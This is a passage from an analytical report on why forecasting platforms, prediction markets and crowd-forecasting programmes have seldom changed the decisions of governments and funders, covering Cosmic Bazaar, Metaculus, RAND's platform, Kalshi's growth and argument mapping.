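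The researchers found their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and some interviewees suggested colleagues. Everyone they spoke to knew something about the market or the ACE competition. The interviews therefore probably understate the role of ignorance, because analysts who had never heard of the market had no chance of being in the sample. The main question was how new forecasting initiatives could get past the research stage and become permanent programmes, which may have encouraged answers about offices, budgets and sponsors. The researchers also counted relevant remarks from other parts of the interviews, but they acknowledge that the results record perceptions and can't establish causes.

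### Why poor usability hardly came up

Only two of the 25 officials said anything that counted as a complaint about ease of use. One wanted a phone app. The other said he had no time for forecasting tools, but he ignored them mainly because he saw no value in them.

This fits the participation figures. Thousands of people managed to trade, so the software can't have been a serious obstacle for contributors, and a better interface would have done little for officials who saw no use for the forecasts. Usability is tempting to work on because designers can improve it without anyone else's permission, but they need permission to get forecasts into the President's Daily Brief.

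Samotin and colleagues note, however, that officials might have said more about usability if more of them had used the tools. One interviewee also said that analysts could have used the market's forecasts in reports more easily if the forecasts had been simpler to cite under the rules for documenting evidence. This was a usability problem for report writers that a better trading screen would not have fixed.

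Ciocca and colleagues emphasize usability much more. They recommend search functions, access from several devices and a quick way to export forecasts into reports, because interviewees and members of an expert working group repeatedly asked for an easy-to-use system. The two accounts are compatible, since people can want a future tool to be convenient even if inconvenience was not what put them off the last one. The export function looks the most promising of these features, because it would help the people who weren't using the forecasts.

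### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year that funding for the American market ran out. It used prediction polls, ranked people by accuracy and offered no material reward. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used only public information to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan or how far Arctic sea ice would extend. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. About 200 of them took part regularly each month, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time.

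By November 2021, Cosmic Bazaar had collected 19,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues offer the platform as a possible model for the United States, largely because so many people across government had joined. But the American market already had wide participation. It averaged 19,000 trades a year over its life, while Cosmic Bazaar collected forecasts at a rate of about 12,000 a year in its first 19 months. The comparison is imperfect because a trade is not quite the same as a poll answer, and Cosmic Bazaar was still new. The figures for Cosmic Bazaar cover participation, but not how often reports cited its forecasts or whether any minister acted on one.

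The more interesting difference is that a government office was responsible for Cosmic Bazaar. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, described it as run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the British office responsible for standards of analysis across government. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by then. INFER was part of a new attempt by the National Intelligence Council to set up crowd forecasting, and was run by a research laboratory at the University of Maryland with Cultivate Labs, Adam Siegel's company. The two programmes agreed to post identical questions on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, then compare the answers. In its announcement, INFER said that both programmes had already had a positive effect on policy, but gave no example.

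INFER lists 1 January 2024 as the closing date for the joint questions. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar itself has closed, and if so when or why, so it is weak evidence about whether a permanent office is enough to keep such a platform in use.

On average, the American officials gave a 74% chance that their government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The meaning of that estimate depends heavily on what counts as adoption, since the classified market ran for a decade but hardly anyone cited it.

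## Public forecasting platforms and the people who fund them

Anyone can join a public forecasting platform, but usually no organisation is waiting to use the forecasts. The intelligence agencies, by contrast, had plenty of officials who might have acted on a forecast. Philanthropists have helped pay for Metaculus and INFER, two of the best-known public platforms.

### Metaculus

Metaculus easily attracts people to its contests, but far fewer forecast regularly. In early 2025, Metaculus (2025) reported that more than 17,000 people from over 100 countries had registered for a contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, over ten times as many as the year before. The Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament, had 1,130 human entrants in spring 2026, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026* only 54 people forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The number of entrants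 had more than doubled from 539 the previous autumn, while the number of these regular forecasters had risen only from 42.

Bridgewater was at least partly interested in recruitment. The contest offered $25,000 in prizes, its first run led to several job offers, and a senior Bridgewater executive wrote an article describing it as a way to spot talent. A contest like this can meet a firm's recruiting goals even if nobody there uses the forecasts.

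Clients who do want forecasts can hire Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, a team with strong records. The best-documented client is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season included aggregate probabilities for the first time, and Metaculus sent the agency monthly reports on threats such as bird flu and measles. So a government agency put probabilities in an official publication, which American intelligence analysts hardly ever did. But the outlook was itself a forecast, and Metaculus does not describe anyone who changed a plan because of it.

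Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of Metaculus's growth. It gave the platform $5.5 million in core funding in 2022, and its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records a further $2.75 million.

### From INFER to RAND

INFER had a more definite audience and listed the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and the State Department among those it supported. It succeeded Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University, and began in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy. According to RAND, the American policy research organisation that later took over INFER, the plan was to expand to classified government sites.

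The platform moved to RAND in February 2024 and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. RAND (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, but most of the impact it described was still expected. Researchers studying Chinese chipmaking were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts, and expected the results to inform policy proposals. Researchers on African security planned to use forecasts in commentaries. One unnamed government body was already using forecasts on places such as Syria and the South China Sea to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. None of these examples showed that forecasts had changed a decision, though the programme had had its new name for only three months.

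In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make its forecasting platform the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but the platform has since closed. RAND's online archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, slightly more forecasts than the classified intelligence market collected in ten years. RAND gives no reason for the closure, but a shortage of contributors seems unlikely to be the cause. Its researchers are still interested in forecasting. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, which argues for fitting forecasting to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use.

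### The dispute over $100 million

Effective altruist donors have given forecasting nearly $100 million, according to an estimate by Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money prediction market Manifold for about a year. In 2026 he argued that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He cites hens that no longer live in cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, but he knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He wrote that donors who make risky grants in the hope of a few large successes have to stop when the successes don't come.

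If forecasts were very useful, Abramovitch would expect most of the money to go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions. Instead, much of it went to platforms and software. He suspects that forecasting has become part of the movement's culture, and that it feels productive because it is an enjoyable game in which people get to be right when others are wrong.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded, shared many of these concerns but thought the work had already influenced important decisions. FRI had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior American national security officials, but could not publish most of the details. It was only a little over three years old. The chief executive thought FRI should be compared with think tanks and publishers of public data such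 as Our World in Data, whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure.

FRI's best public example concerns AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Forecasters in one of its tournaments predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon become too easy to be informative. The tournament also showed that progress on these benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects on society. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for better benchmarks, and told FRI that the tournament had played a part in the decision. Forecasts did influence how a funder spent money in this case, but Open Philanthropy had also given FRI grants, so the example is weak evidence of demand outside the small circle that already supported forecasting.

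Much of FRI's other public evidence is citations, including in the International AI Safety Report and the *New York Times*. Citations are good evidence that people read the forecasts, but not that the forecasts have changed decisions. The confidential cases could be much stronger evidence, since security agencies and AI companies make consequential choices and rarely explain them in public. FRI says it has described these cases to its funders and asked them to judge how valuable they were. An independent reviewer could also assess the cases, check with the officials involved, and publish a verdict without the confidential details.

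Abramovitch's argument therefore shows a lack of public successes, but there may be private ones. Confidentiality explains this lack better for FRI than for the public platforms, whose questions and forecasts anyone can see. If those forecasts had changed many important decisions, more examples would probably have become public by now.

Influence can also be harmful. One critic thought the superforecasters in FRI's tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI far too low, and suggested that FRI's advice might have made AI companies' policies worse. FRI replied that its work on those policies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree.

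The comparison with think tanks is a reasonable guide to the type of benefit to expect, but it can't show that the money was well spent, because the evaluations of think tanks are poor too. FRI's chief executive made the same point. Another critic observed that little of the reply would remain without its AI examples, and concluded that FRI should have to compete with other work on AI safety. FRI broadly accepted that comparison.

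A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating how much spending forecasts inform and how far they improve it. The researcher was confident that organisations spending over $100 billion a year between them were interested in forecasts, but expected most to do nothing substantive with them. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 1% more effective. The gain is

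$100 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = $10 million a year.

If the improvement were 5%, the gain would be $50 million. By one commenter's count, a single donor, Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, granted $15.9 million in 2025, which is more than the first estimate but less than a third of the second. Nobody has measured either percentage, and Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small guess by a very large number.

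### Why the Forecasting Fund closed

Open Philanthropy had a dedicated forecasting team by January 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools. It had planned to award $8 million to $10 million, but now expected to fund fewer projects.

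The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including an AI fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either statement, so the closure does not show that it thought forecasting had failed. Abramovitch welcomed the news but expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

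As a result, forecasting projects will probably have to compete for funding with other ways of reducing the risks from AI. Coefficient Giving was already moving towards a stricter standard of usefulness. In its request for proposals, it asked for forecasts that could guide action, and warned that a candidate's chances rising from 45% to 60% would have no clear policy implications for most people. It also favoured applicants who could show that decision-makers wanted their project.

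### Why ministers seldom see a percentage

The executive director of the Swift Centre, the forecasting group that Michael Story works with, used to be a senior policy adviser at the British Treasury and led its team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the director describes what happens when an official puts a probability in advice to a minister. Senior officials and the minister's private office have to clear the advice first, and they will probably send a bare percentage back as too technical. If it gets through, the minister may not know what to do with it. Some of the ministers the director worked with couldn't read a graph properly.

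Like Story, the director thinks forecasters spend too long perfecting the wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they first need help choosing the question. People building AI forecasting tools told the director the same thing about their users.

On this account, forecasts are most useful for exposing disagreement. Two officials can both call an outcome "likely" and leave a meeting thinking they agree. If one writes down 40% and the other 80%, they have to explain the difference. The final advice to the minister might be better reasoned even if it contains no numbers.

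Different groups' forecasts on the same question can differ widely. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, asked several groups about future aid funding. On one question, its own staff answered 38%, a group of superforecasters answered 45%, and nine Metaculus forecasters answered 78%. A gap of 40 points is a good reason to ask what each group is assuming, even before anyone knows which was closest.

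The director also blames funders. The Bank of England and the training team for Britain's 50,000 policy officials both wanted forecasting workshops, but the director couldn't raise the money to run them or to keep operating through six months of government procurement. Donors spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and on reports that officials said they had no time to read. The director adds that donors continued even after Britain had closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar.

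The Swift Centre sells the sort of help the director recommends, and much of this account is one person's recollection. The director's claim that effective altruist organisations rarely use forecasts in their own decisions also seems too broad, since Coefficient Giving says its grant-makers often predict the outcomes of their grants to test their judgement.

### The Czech trial

The think tank Czech Priorities has tried something close to what the director recommends. From October 2022 to March 2023, its *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* based almost all of its 54 questions on the needs of 16 institutions, mostly Czech ministries and public bodies. Topics included school deferrals, demand for teachers, household debt and the end of the Covid-19 pandemic.

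The organisers first held several meetings with each institution to find out what its officials needed, ideally before explaining what a forecasting question looks like. Forecasters on a private section of Metaculus then spent about three weeks on each topic, with an average of 72 people answering. Finally, the organisers wrote a report with the probabilities and the reasoning behind them, and met the officials again to plan how to use it. They sometimes drafted emails for officials to forward to colleagues.

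This work produced modest results. A handful of partners acted on the reports. One report informed the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. The Slovak finance ministry had asked for the probabilities of extreme economic outcomes so it could check its own judgements. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in longer-term policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. It warned others attempting similar work to expect only about a quarter of promising leads to complete the process.

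Asking officials what they want to know helps, but it isn't enough. Czech Priorities found that partners seldom acted on the forecasts when they had chosen a topic because it was generally useful or might support a case they were already making. Forecasts worked better when they fed into analysis already under way. Officials also kept asking about the distant future. This suited their plans, but it meant the organisers couldn't score many of the forecasts and found it harder to keep forecasters interested. Over six months, the number of forecasters active each week fell from about 160 to about 40.

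The organisation's clearest success came before the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the organisation's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would come to the Czech Republic. Widely quoted estimates put the number in the tens of thousands by the end of 2022. The organisation turned its forecast into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people, and used them in a study of how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries used the study to plan support with housing, schooling and jobs. More than 430,000 people eventually came.

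The trial supports the director's view of how forecasts get through government, since officials received scenarios inside a study they could use at once rather than a probability they had to interpret. It is weaker evidence about exposing disagreement. Officials liked seeing the forecasters' reasons, but the organisers did not test whether those reasons revealed hidden differences. All of the evidence comes from the organisers, and nobody knows what the ministries would have done without the trial.

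### Do buyers want accuracy?

In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, Robin Hanson suggests a more cynical explanation, which is that people want things other than accuracy from forecasters. When he tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, they usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but weren't interested. He suggests that readers enjoy associating themselves with an impressive pundit who has a clear philosophy. Managers need to look authoritative to keep staff and allies behind a project, and a record of their mistakes would undermine that. They also may not want an accurate estimate of whether they will meet a deadline, because teams tend to work harder when they believe the deadline is neither safe nor hopeless.

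Some of the Czech evidence fits. Respected experts' names on a report probably did little to increase the trust of the officials who had asked for it, but they mattered when those officials showed it to departments that knew nothing about forecasting. An analyst replying to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* added that organisations sometimes commission a large, expensive forecast mostly to justify a conclusion they have already reached. Abramovitch thinks donors fund forecasting partly because it is a mark of belonging, which is similar to Hanson's theory about managers.

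A buyer can care about accuracy and still sensibly decline to pay for better forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* points out that buyers usually don't know what better forecasts would cost them or whether the questions would bear on their decisions. The Good Judgment Project measured how much its methods improved accuracy, but not how much time its forecasters spent. Organising a tournament can take little staff time. A Norwegian defence research institute ran one for three years, with 1,375 participants, using less than half of one researcher's annual work. Most of that time went into writing questions, which determine whether the answers are relevant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters no longer have a statistically significant lead over the best AI forecasters, so cost should matter less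 now.

Hanson could reply that his companies had accepted that the forecasts were cheap. But their polite agreement with a sales pitch is poor evidence of what they believed, since he himself says that people pretend to care more about accuracy than they do. They could also have thought the forecasts were accurate but useless to them.

The refugee forecast is some evidence against a strong version of Hanson's view. Czech ministries used a figure far above the usual estimates because they urgently had to plan for something. They may have found the figure easier to accept because few of them had staked their reputations on a lower one. Hanson's argument is more convincing when leaders have already committed themselves. Adam Siegel's clients, for example, ignored forecasts that would have forced them to admit a mistake. Hanson's remedy was to legalise betting and make it shameful to disagree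 in public and then refuse a bet.

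## Public betting markets, from few traders to billions of dollars

The United States has nearly tried the first half of Hanson's remedy, and Americans can now bet real money on elections, wars and football. Before the boom, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, May 2024) that the law was not the main reason these markets were small. They did not expect dramatic growth even if every legal obstacle disappeared.

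### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Most prediction markets were already legal in the United States when Whitaker and Mazlish wrote, though the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) still prohibited election betting, the main exception. Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the CFTC, offered contracts on the Oscars, the number of tornadoes in a month and prescriptions for Ozempic. Few people traded them. Only ten contracts on Kalshi had attracted more than $100,000, and the three most popular were about American interest rates, which investors could already bet on in futures markets.

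Britain allows betting on elections as well as sport, so it shows what happens without a ban. Betfair, a large British betting exchange, had only a few dozen non-sport markets and listed politics as a tab within sport. About £12 million was in play on the American presidential election, roughly what people bet on a single cricket match.

Whitaker and Mazlish explained this by dividing traders into three groups. Savers want their money to grow. Shares suit them because companies earn profits, but in a prediction market every dollar won is a dollar someone else lost, and the platform takes a fee. Gamblers want excitement and prefer to get it soon. In late March 2024, Betfair customers had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match already under way at a minor tournament in Naples. Sharps, the skilled traders, want to profit from better analysis, so they need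 savers or gamblers to trade against.

### Why sharps avoid each other

The no-trade theorem in economics covers the extreme case of a market with only sharps. Suppose two rational traders start with the same beliefs, and then each learns something in private. Each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Neither enjoys betting or needs insurance. One offers to pay 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes.

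1. The seller realises that the buyer must have learned something that makes the contract look worth more than 55 cents. The seller should accept only if their own information outweighs this.
2. The buyer can work that out too, so the seller's acceptance is bad news about the contract. The buyer should make the offer only if 55 cents would still look cheap after the seller said yes.
3. Now take all the situations in which both would agree to the trade. Because the traders started with the same beliefs, they agree on how often the bill passes in those situations.
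4. If it passes more than 55% of the time, the seller loses on average. If it passes less than 55% of the time, the buyer does. At exactly 55% they break even, and any fee means they both lose.

The theorem's two traders can't both expect to gain, so they don't trade. Real traders are less cautious, and Whitaker and Mazlish call the theorem an unrealistic limit case. But they think a market gets closer to that limit as savers and gamblers leave. They compare the skilled traders who remain to poker champions who would rather play drunk tourists than each other.

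The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024), added that casual bettors also depend on skilled bettors. Casual bettors can safely ignore the odds because skilled bettors keep them roughly fair. He doubted that elections would attract enough money from careless bettors, since anyone can look up the polling averages.

Without that money, a wrong price can last. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, a skilled trader thinks it is worth 60, and $100 of buying would push the price to 60. At an average price of 55 cents, the trader gets about 182 contracts and expects to make $9, which hardly pays for an hour's research.

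### The reply from weather and volatility

*Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024) objects that the same reasoning would rule out markets that already exist. Investors trade contracts on the weather and on the VIX, an index of how much they expect American share prices to swing. These contracts are also zero-sum, and according to the reply, only sharps trade them.

That description is doubtful. A farmer might sensibly pay $12 for a contract with a 10% chance of paying $100 if the money would arrive when drought had ruined the harvest. The farmer loses $2 on average but is better protected, so both sides can benefit even if both are rational and well informed. Whitaker and Mazlish had already made an exception for this kind of hedging, which they thought helped explain the huge markets in options, currencies and insurance. But they doubted that many people needed to hedge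 against a particular law being passed, because investors mostly care about its effect on prices and can hedge against that directly.

The reply makes a better case that useful markets can be slow to appear. Contracts on the VIX took five or six years to attract much trading. The American government introduced inflation-linked bonds, now very popular, only in 1997. The Department of Agriculture more or less invented a form of rainfall insurance for farmers, including the measurements that decide the payouts. So some prediction markets may be missing because nobody has sponsored them yet.

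### What a subsidy costs

A sponsor can take the place of the missing gamblers by paying for an automated market maker, like those at Ford and Koch but with real money. Robin Hanson designed the best-known kind. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts it has sold on outcome i, each paying $1 if that outcome happens. Its cost function is

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)),

where n is the number of possible outcomes. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means more liquidity.

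This design limits the sponsor's loss. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b ln n. By the end, the market maker has collected C(q) − b ln n, and it pays out qᵢ if outcome i happens. C(q) is always at least qᵢ, so the loss can't exceed b ln n. For a yes/no question with b = $10,000, the maximum loss is $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931. If trading stays open until the answer is obvious, traders will push the price almost all the way to the right answer, and the sponsor will lose nearly that much.

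Suppose the price is 50 cents and a trader discovers that the true probability is 75%. To push the price to 75 cents, the trader buys 10,986 contracts for $6,931. The trader makes $4,055 if the event happens and loses the $6,931 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of about $1,308. This might satisfy a hobbyist, but Whitaker and Mazlish thought large trading firms would want profits in the millions. For the same discovery to earn an expected profit of $1 million, b would have to be about $7.6 million, and the sponsor could lose $5.3 million on that question.

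Subsidizing markets on a thousand yes/no questions could cost $6.9 million at the lower level of subsidy and $5.3 billion at the higher level. The $15.9 million that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund reportedly granted in 2025 would have covered about 2,300 questions at the lower level.

It is also hard to split the cost among the people who benefit, because anyone can read a public price without paying. Gelman sees this as a reason for a government or foundation to pay, as with other public goods. A commenter on his post pointed out that it also weakens one of Whitaker and Mazlish's arguments. They took private firms' failure to adopt prediction markets as a sign that existing sources already met most of the demand, but firms may not produce a valuable forecast if they can't charge for it.

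Even a sponsor willing to subsidize a market may do better to hire one good team. A subsidy has to reward a whole crowd, while a team can also explain its reasoning and say how its forecast would change under different policies. The Czech ministries wanted something closer to what a team provides.

### The boom and the courts

Public betting markets eventually attracted gamblers. In *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, Gouker (2026) puts trading on Kalshi at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. The investment firm a16z counted $123.6 billion of trading across the industry in October, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026).

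The October figure overstates the money at stake because it is notional volume, which counts each contract at the amount it could pay out. A contract bought for 5 cents counts as $1. Still, the exchange has grown enormously since May 2024, when it had only ten contracts above $100,000.

In a 2026 essay, the political commentator Richard Hanania dates the surge in trading to mid-2025, when the new administration was letting the companies do more or less as they liked. He calls this "de facto legalization", though the law is still disputed. Kalshi says its sports contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract under federal law, so state gambling laws don't apply to them. The Trump administration supports the company, but many states disagree.

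Federal appeals courts also disagree with each other. In April 2026, the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). In August, another appeals court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading the sports contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). New Jersey then asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter (NPR, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*).

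In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. The law professor Steve Vladeck, who describes both cases in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), counted three petitions before the Supreme Court by 9 November and thought the Court would have to step in, perhaps this term. The CFTC is also revising its rules. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), published in June, it proposed a definition of "gaming", one of the grounds on which it can refuse a contract.

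Most of the legal fight is about sport because most of the betting is on sport. Much less is bet on elections. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde's (2026) analysis for the Pew Research Center, found $2.7 billion of trading on the year's elections. Kalshi's trading averaged more than that every two days in the third quarter, although the two figures may not count trades in the same way. The 2024 elections drew $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidency.

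### Looking for useful questions among 194,000 markets

Dan Schwarz, the engineer behind Google's second internal market, tried to find out how much of this betting produces information useful to other people. In Asterisk, he describes collecting all of the markets, about 194,000, on Kalshi and its cryptocurrency-based rival Polymarket from the start of 2024 to 8 March 2026.

He first removed whole categories, including sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment, share prices and bets on which words a public figure would say, which left about 13,500 markets. He then used his own company's AI tools to sort these by the kind of benefit they might provide, adjusting the criteria until the results satisfied him. He judged 6,797 markets potentially useful, or about one in 29 of those he started with.

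| Possible use | Markets | Trading volume | What Schwarz found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitical risks are the largest group, and news outlets report the prices |
| Planning around policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few famous questions dominate, such as $288 million on a government shutdown |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of the volume is on federal interest rates, which other sources already forecast |
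| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds of the volume is speculation about the Epstein files |
| Finding new information | Some dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | The AI questions are too short-term or too poorly judged to guide a decision |

Sport made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. On Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80%. Monthly trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million in late 2024 and was about $466 million in early 2026. The median useful market shrank from $81,000 to $42,000.

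Two features of the data make this look somewhat worse than it is. The spike in November 2024 came from two markets, on Donald Trump's inauguration and on Romania's annulled election, which together drew $727 million. Schwarz also dates markets by when they opened, and 1,094 of them were still trading, so the most recent months were incomplete. The result also depends on his choice of categories, which excluded company earnings, for example, though he concedes that forecasting them could be useful in theory. But useful trading would have had to grow many times over to keep pace with the rest, and none of these adjustments is nearly that large.

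Schwarz has a commercial interest in the result. He runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and research, and he expects chatbots to replace prediction markets as a source of forecasts. He has also long been enthusiastic about the markets, so the findings go against his earlier hopes. An independent team could check his classification by asking people who make decisions in each field to sort a sample of the markets.

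This may have begun to change since his data ended. Robinhood, a share-trading app that also offers these contracts, told investors that subjects other than sport made up about 30% of such trading in the third quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the second. Some of that shift may be temporary, since the football World Cup had increased sports betting in June and the midterms were approaching in the autumn. The 30% also includes all non-sport bets, whether or not they are on useful questions.

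### Whether more money made the prices more accurate

Whitaker and Mazlish expected gamblers to attract sharps, skilled traders who would correct the prices. Schwarz's data allow a rough test of this. He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled with the eventual outcomes, using Brier scores and a measure of calibration. Because some subjects are harder to forecast than others, he compared similar markets on the same platform.

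Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the highest-volume short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed traders, and that experts need time to join. Some high-volume markets may also have few traders, each betting thousands of dollars.

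A small share of traders is certainly profiting from the gamblers. Hanania cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which the top 0.1% of traders on Polymarket made 67% of the profits. He attributes most of this to bots and insiders, though one of his readers replied that many of the biggest winners rely on their own judgement. Either way, such traders can make a living betting on sport and short-term cryptocurrency prices without correcting forecasts on subjects like tariffs.

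It is also unclear whether the new markets are more accurate than older ways of forecasting. Schwarz found too few shared questions to compare them with Metaculus or with play-money markets. Whitaker and Mazlish cited research on the 2022 midterms in which a polling website, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold all did better than the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt. But those real-money markets were tiny by today's standards.

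### The readers who turned up

Schwarz thinks supply and demand are roughly in balance for only one use, risk monitoring. The median risk-monitoring market had $82,000 of trading, and 199 of these markets settled daily or weekly, which lets readers follow a conflict almost as it happens. Reuters has reported the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the *Wall Street Journal* the odds of a ceasefire in the 2026 Iran war. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts were dismissing the idea of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, the markets put the chance of one that week at 58%, with the bombers already on their way.

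Readers who see these numbers in a news story don't need to visit a betting site, or even know what a prediction market is. This is an advantage over the classified intelligence market, whose forecasts almost never reached the reports that officials read. There is good evidence that the public forecasts reach readers, but much less that decision-makers use them. Schwarz names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries, but he gives no example of one that changed its plans because of a price.

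The markets also tend to follow the news rather than lead it, because a story has to be fairly big before enough people will bet on it. Kalshi launched in July 2021 with weekly questions on Covid-19 cases and vaccination, the kind public health experts might have wanted, but trading averaged only $8,000 per question. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, which they later did. As far as Schwarz can tell, no hospital system or public health agency ever used the forecasts.

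### Which parts of the 2024 argument survived

Trading grew rapidly once the American government stopped obstructing it, so the prediction that legal change would make little difference was wrong. Britain was a misleading comparison because its gamblers already had legal bookmakers for sport, while Kalshi could offer sports bets in American states that ban or tax them.

Whitaker and Mazlish also underestimated how easily a platform could offer gamblers quick bets on almost anything. Some gamblers will also wait for a result, at least in a famous contest. Radde reports that by 4 November 2026 people had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 presidential election, more than on all the 2026 elections.

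Whitaker and Mazlish's account of what each group wants has held up better. Nothing suggests that savers have moved their pensions into event contracts. One of Hanania's readers points out that Kalshi now pays interest on some positions, which makes long-term bets cheaper to hold, but Whitaker and Mazlish had already argued that a savings account would still be at least as good. Gamblers mostly chose sport, as the theory implies. Long-term questions on specialised subjects still attract little money, so the case for subsidising them looks about as strong as it did in 2024.

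Legal restrictions therefore explain the earlier shortage of betting much better than they explain the shortage of useful forecasts. Legalisation brought in many traders, but which questions got answered depended on what interested them.

Hanania credits Whitaker and Mazlish with ending his belief that prediction markets would transform the search for truth. He argues that people who care about which economic policies work have better uses for their money than a slow bet against equally informed people. He thinks prestige might attract them even though profit doesn't. For example, Polymarket could pay for Hanson or Philip Tetlock to run a university centre that tested the predictions of rival ideologies, with real money at stake and probably a heavy subsidy.

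The earlier histories partly support this. Among the three companies, Koch had the most active traders, and their only reward was publicity. Cosmic Bazaar attracted civil servants with a ranking. But prestige mainly solves the problem of finding contributors. Metaculus has offered forecasters a public reputation for more than ten years and produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts, but Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, says institutions have made little use of them.

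## Argument mapping software

Contributing to an argument map takes more effort than trading in a prediction market, which a person can do by clicking a button. Contributors first have to break their reasoning into its parts, and few adults do this unless somebody requires it, even though students who learn mapping seem to get better at critical thinking.

### From a letter to a map

Suppose a resident writes to the city council:

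> Please close the street to cars. It's dangerous, and the fumes are awful. I know the shops are afraid of losing customers, but most people walk there anyway.

As a map, the argument might look like this:

- Claim: The city should close the street to cars.
  - Support: Cars on the street put people in danger.
  - Support: Car fumes make the street unpleasant.
  - Objection: The shops would lose customers.
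    - Objection to that: Most customers come on foot.

Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, describe four tasks that software designers had to juggle when they were learning to draw maps like this. For the resident's letter, the tasks involve these decisions:

| Task | What the resident has to decide | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbundling | Where to divide the text to get five items | 4 |
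| Classification | Whether each item is the main claim, a support or an objection | 5 |
| Naming | A short label for each item that makes sense on its own | 5 |
| Structuring | Which item each of the lower four belongs under | 4 |

Mapping the 28-word letter takes 18 decisions, and the resident could write it without consciously making any of them. By the same count, a map of n items takes 4n − 2 decisions.

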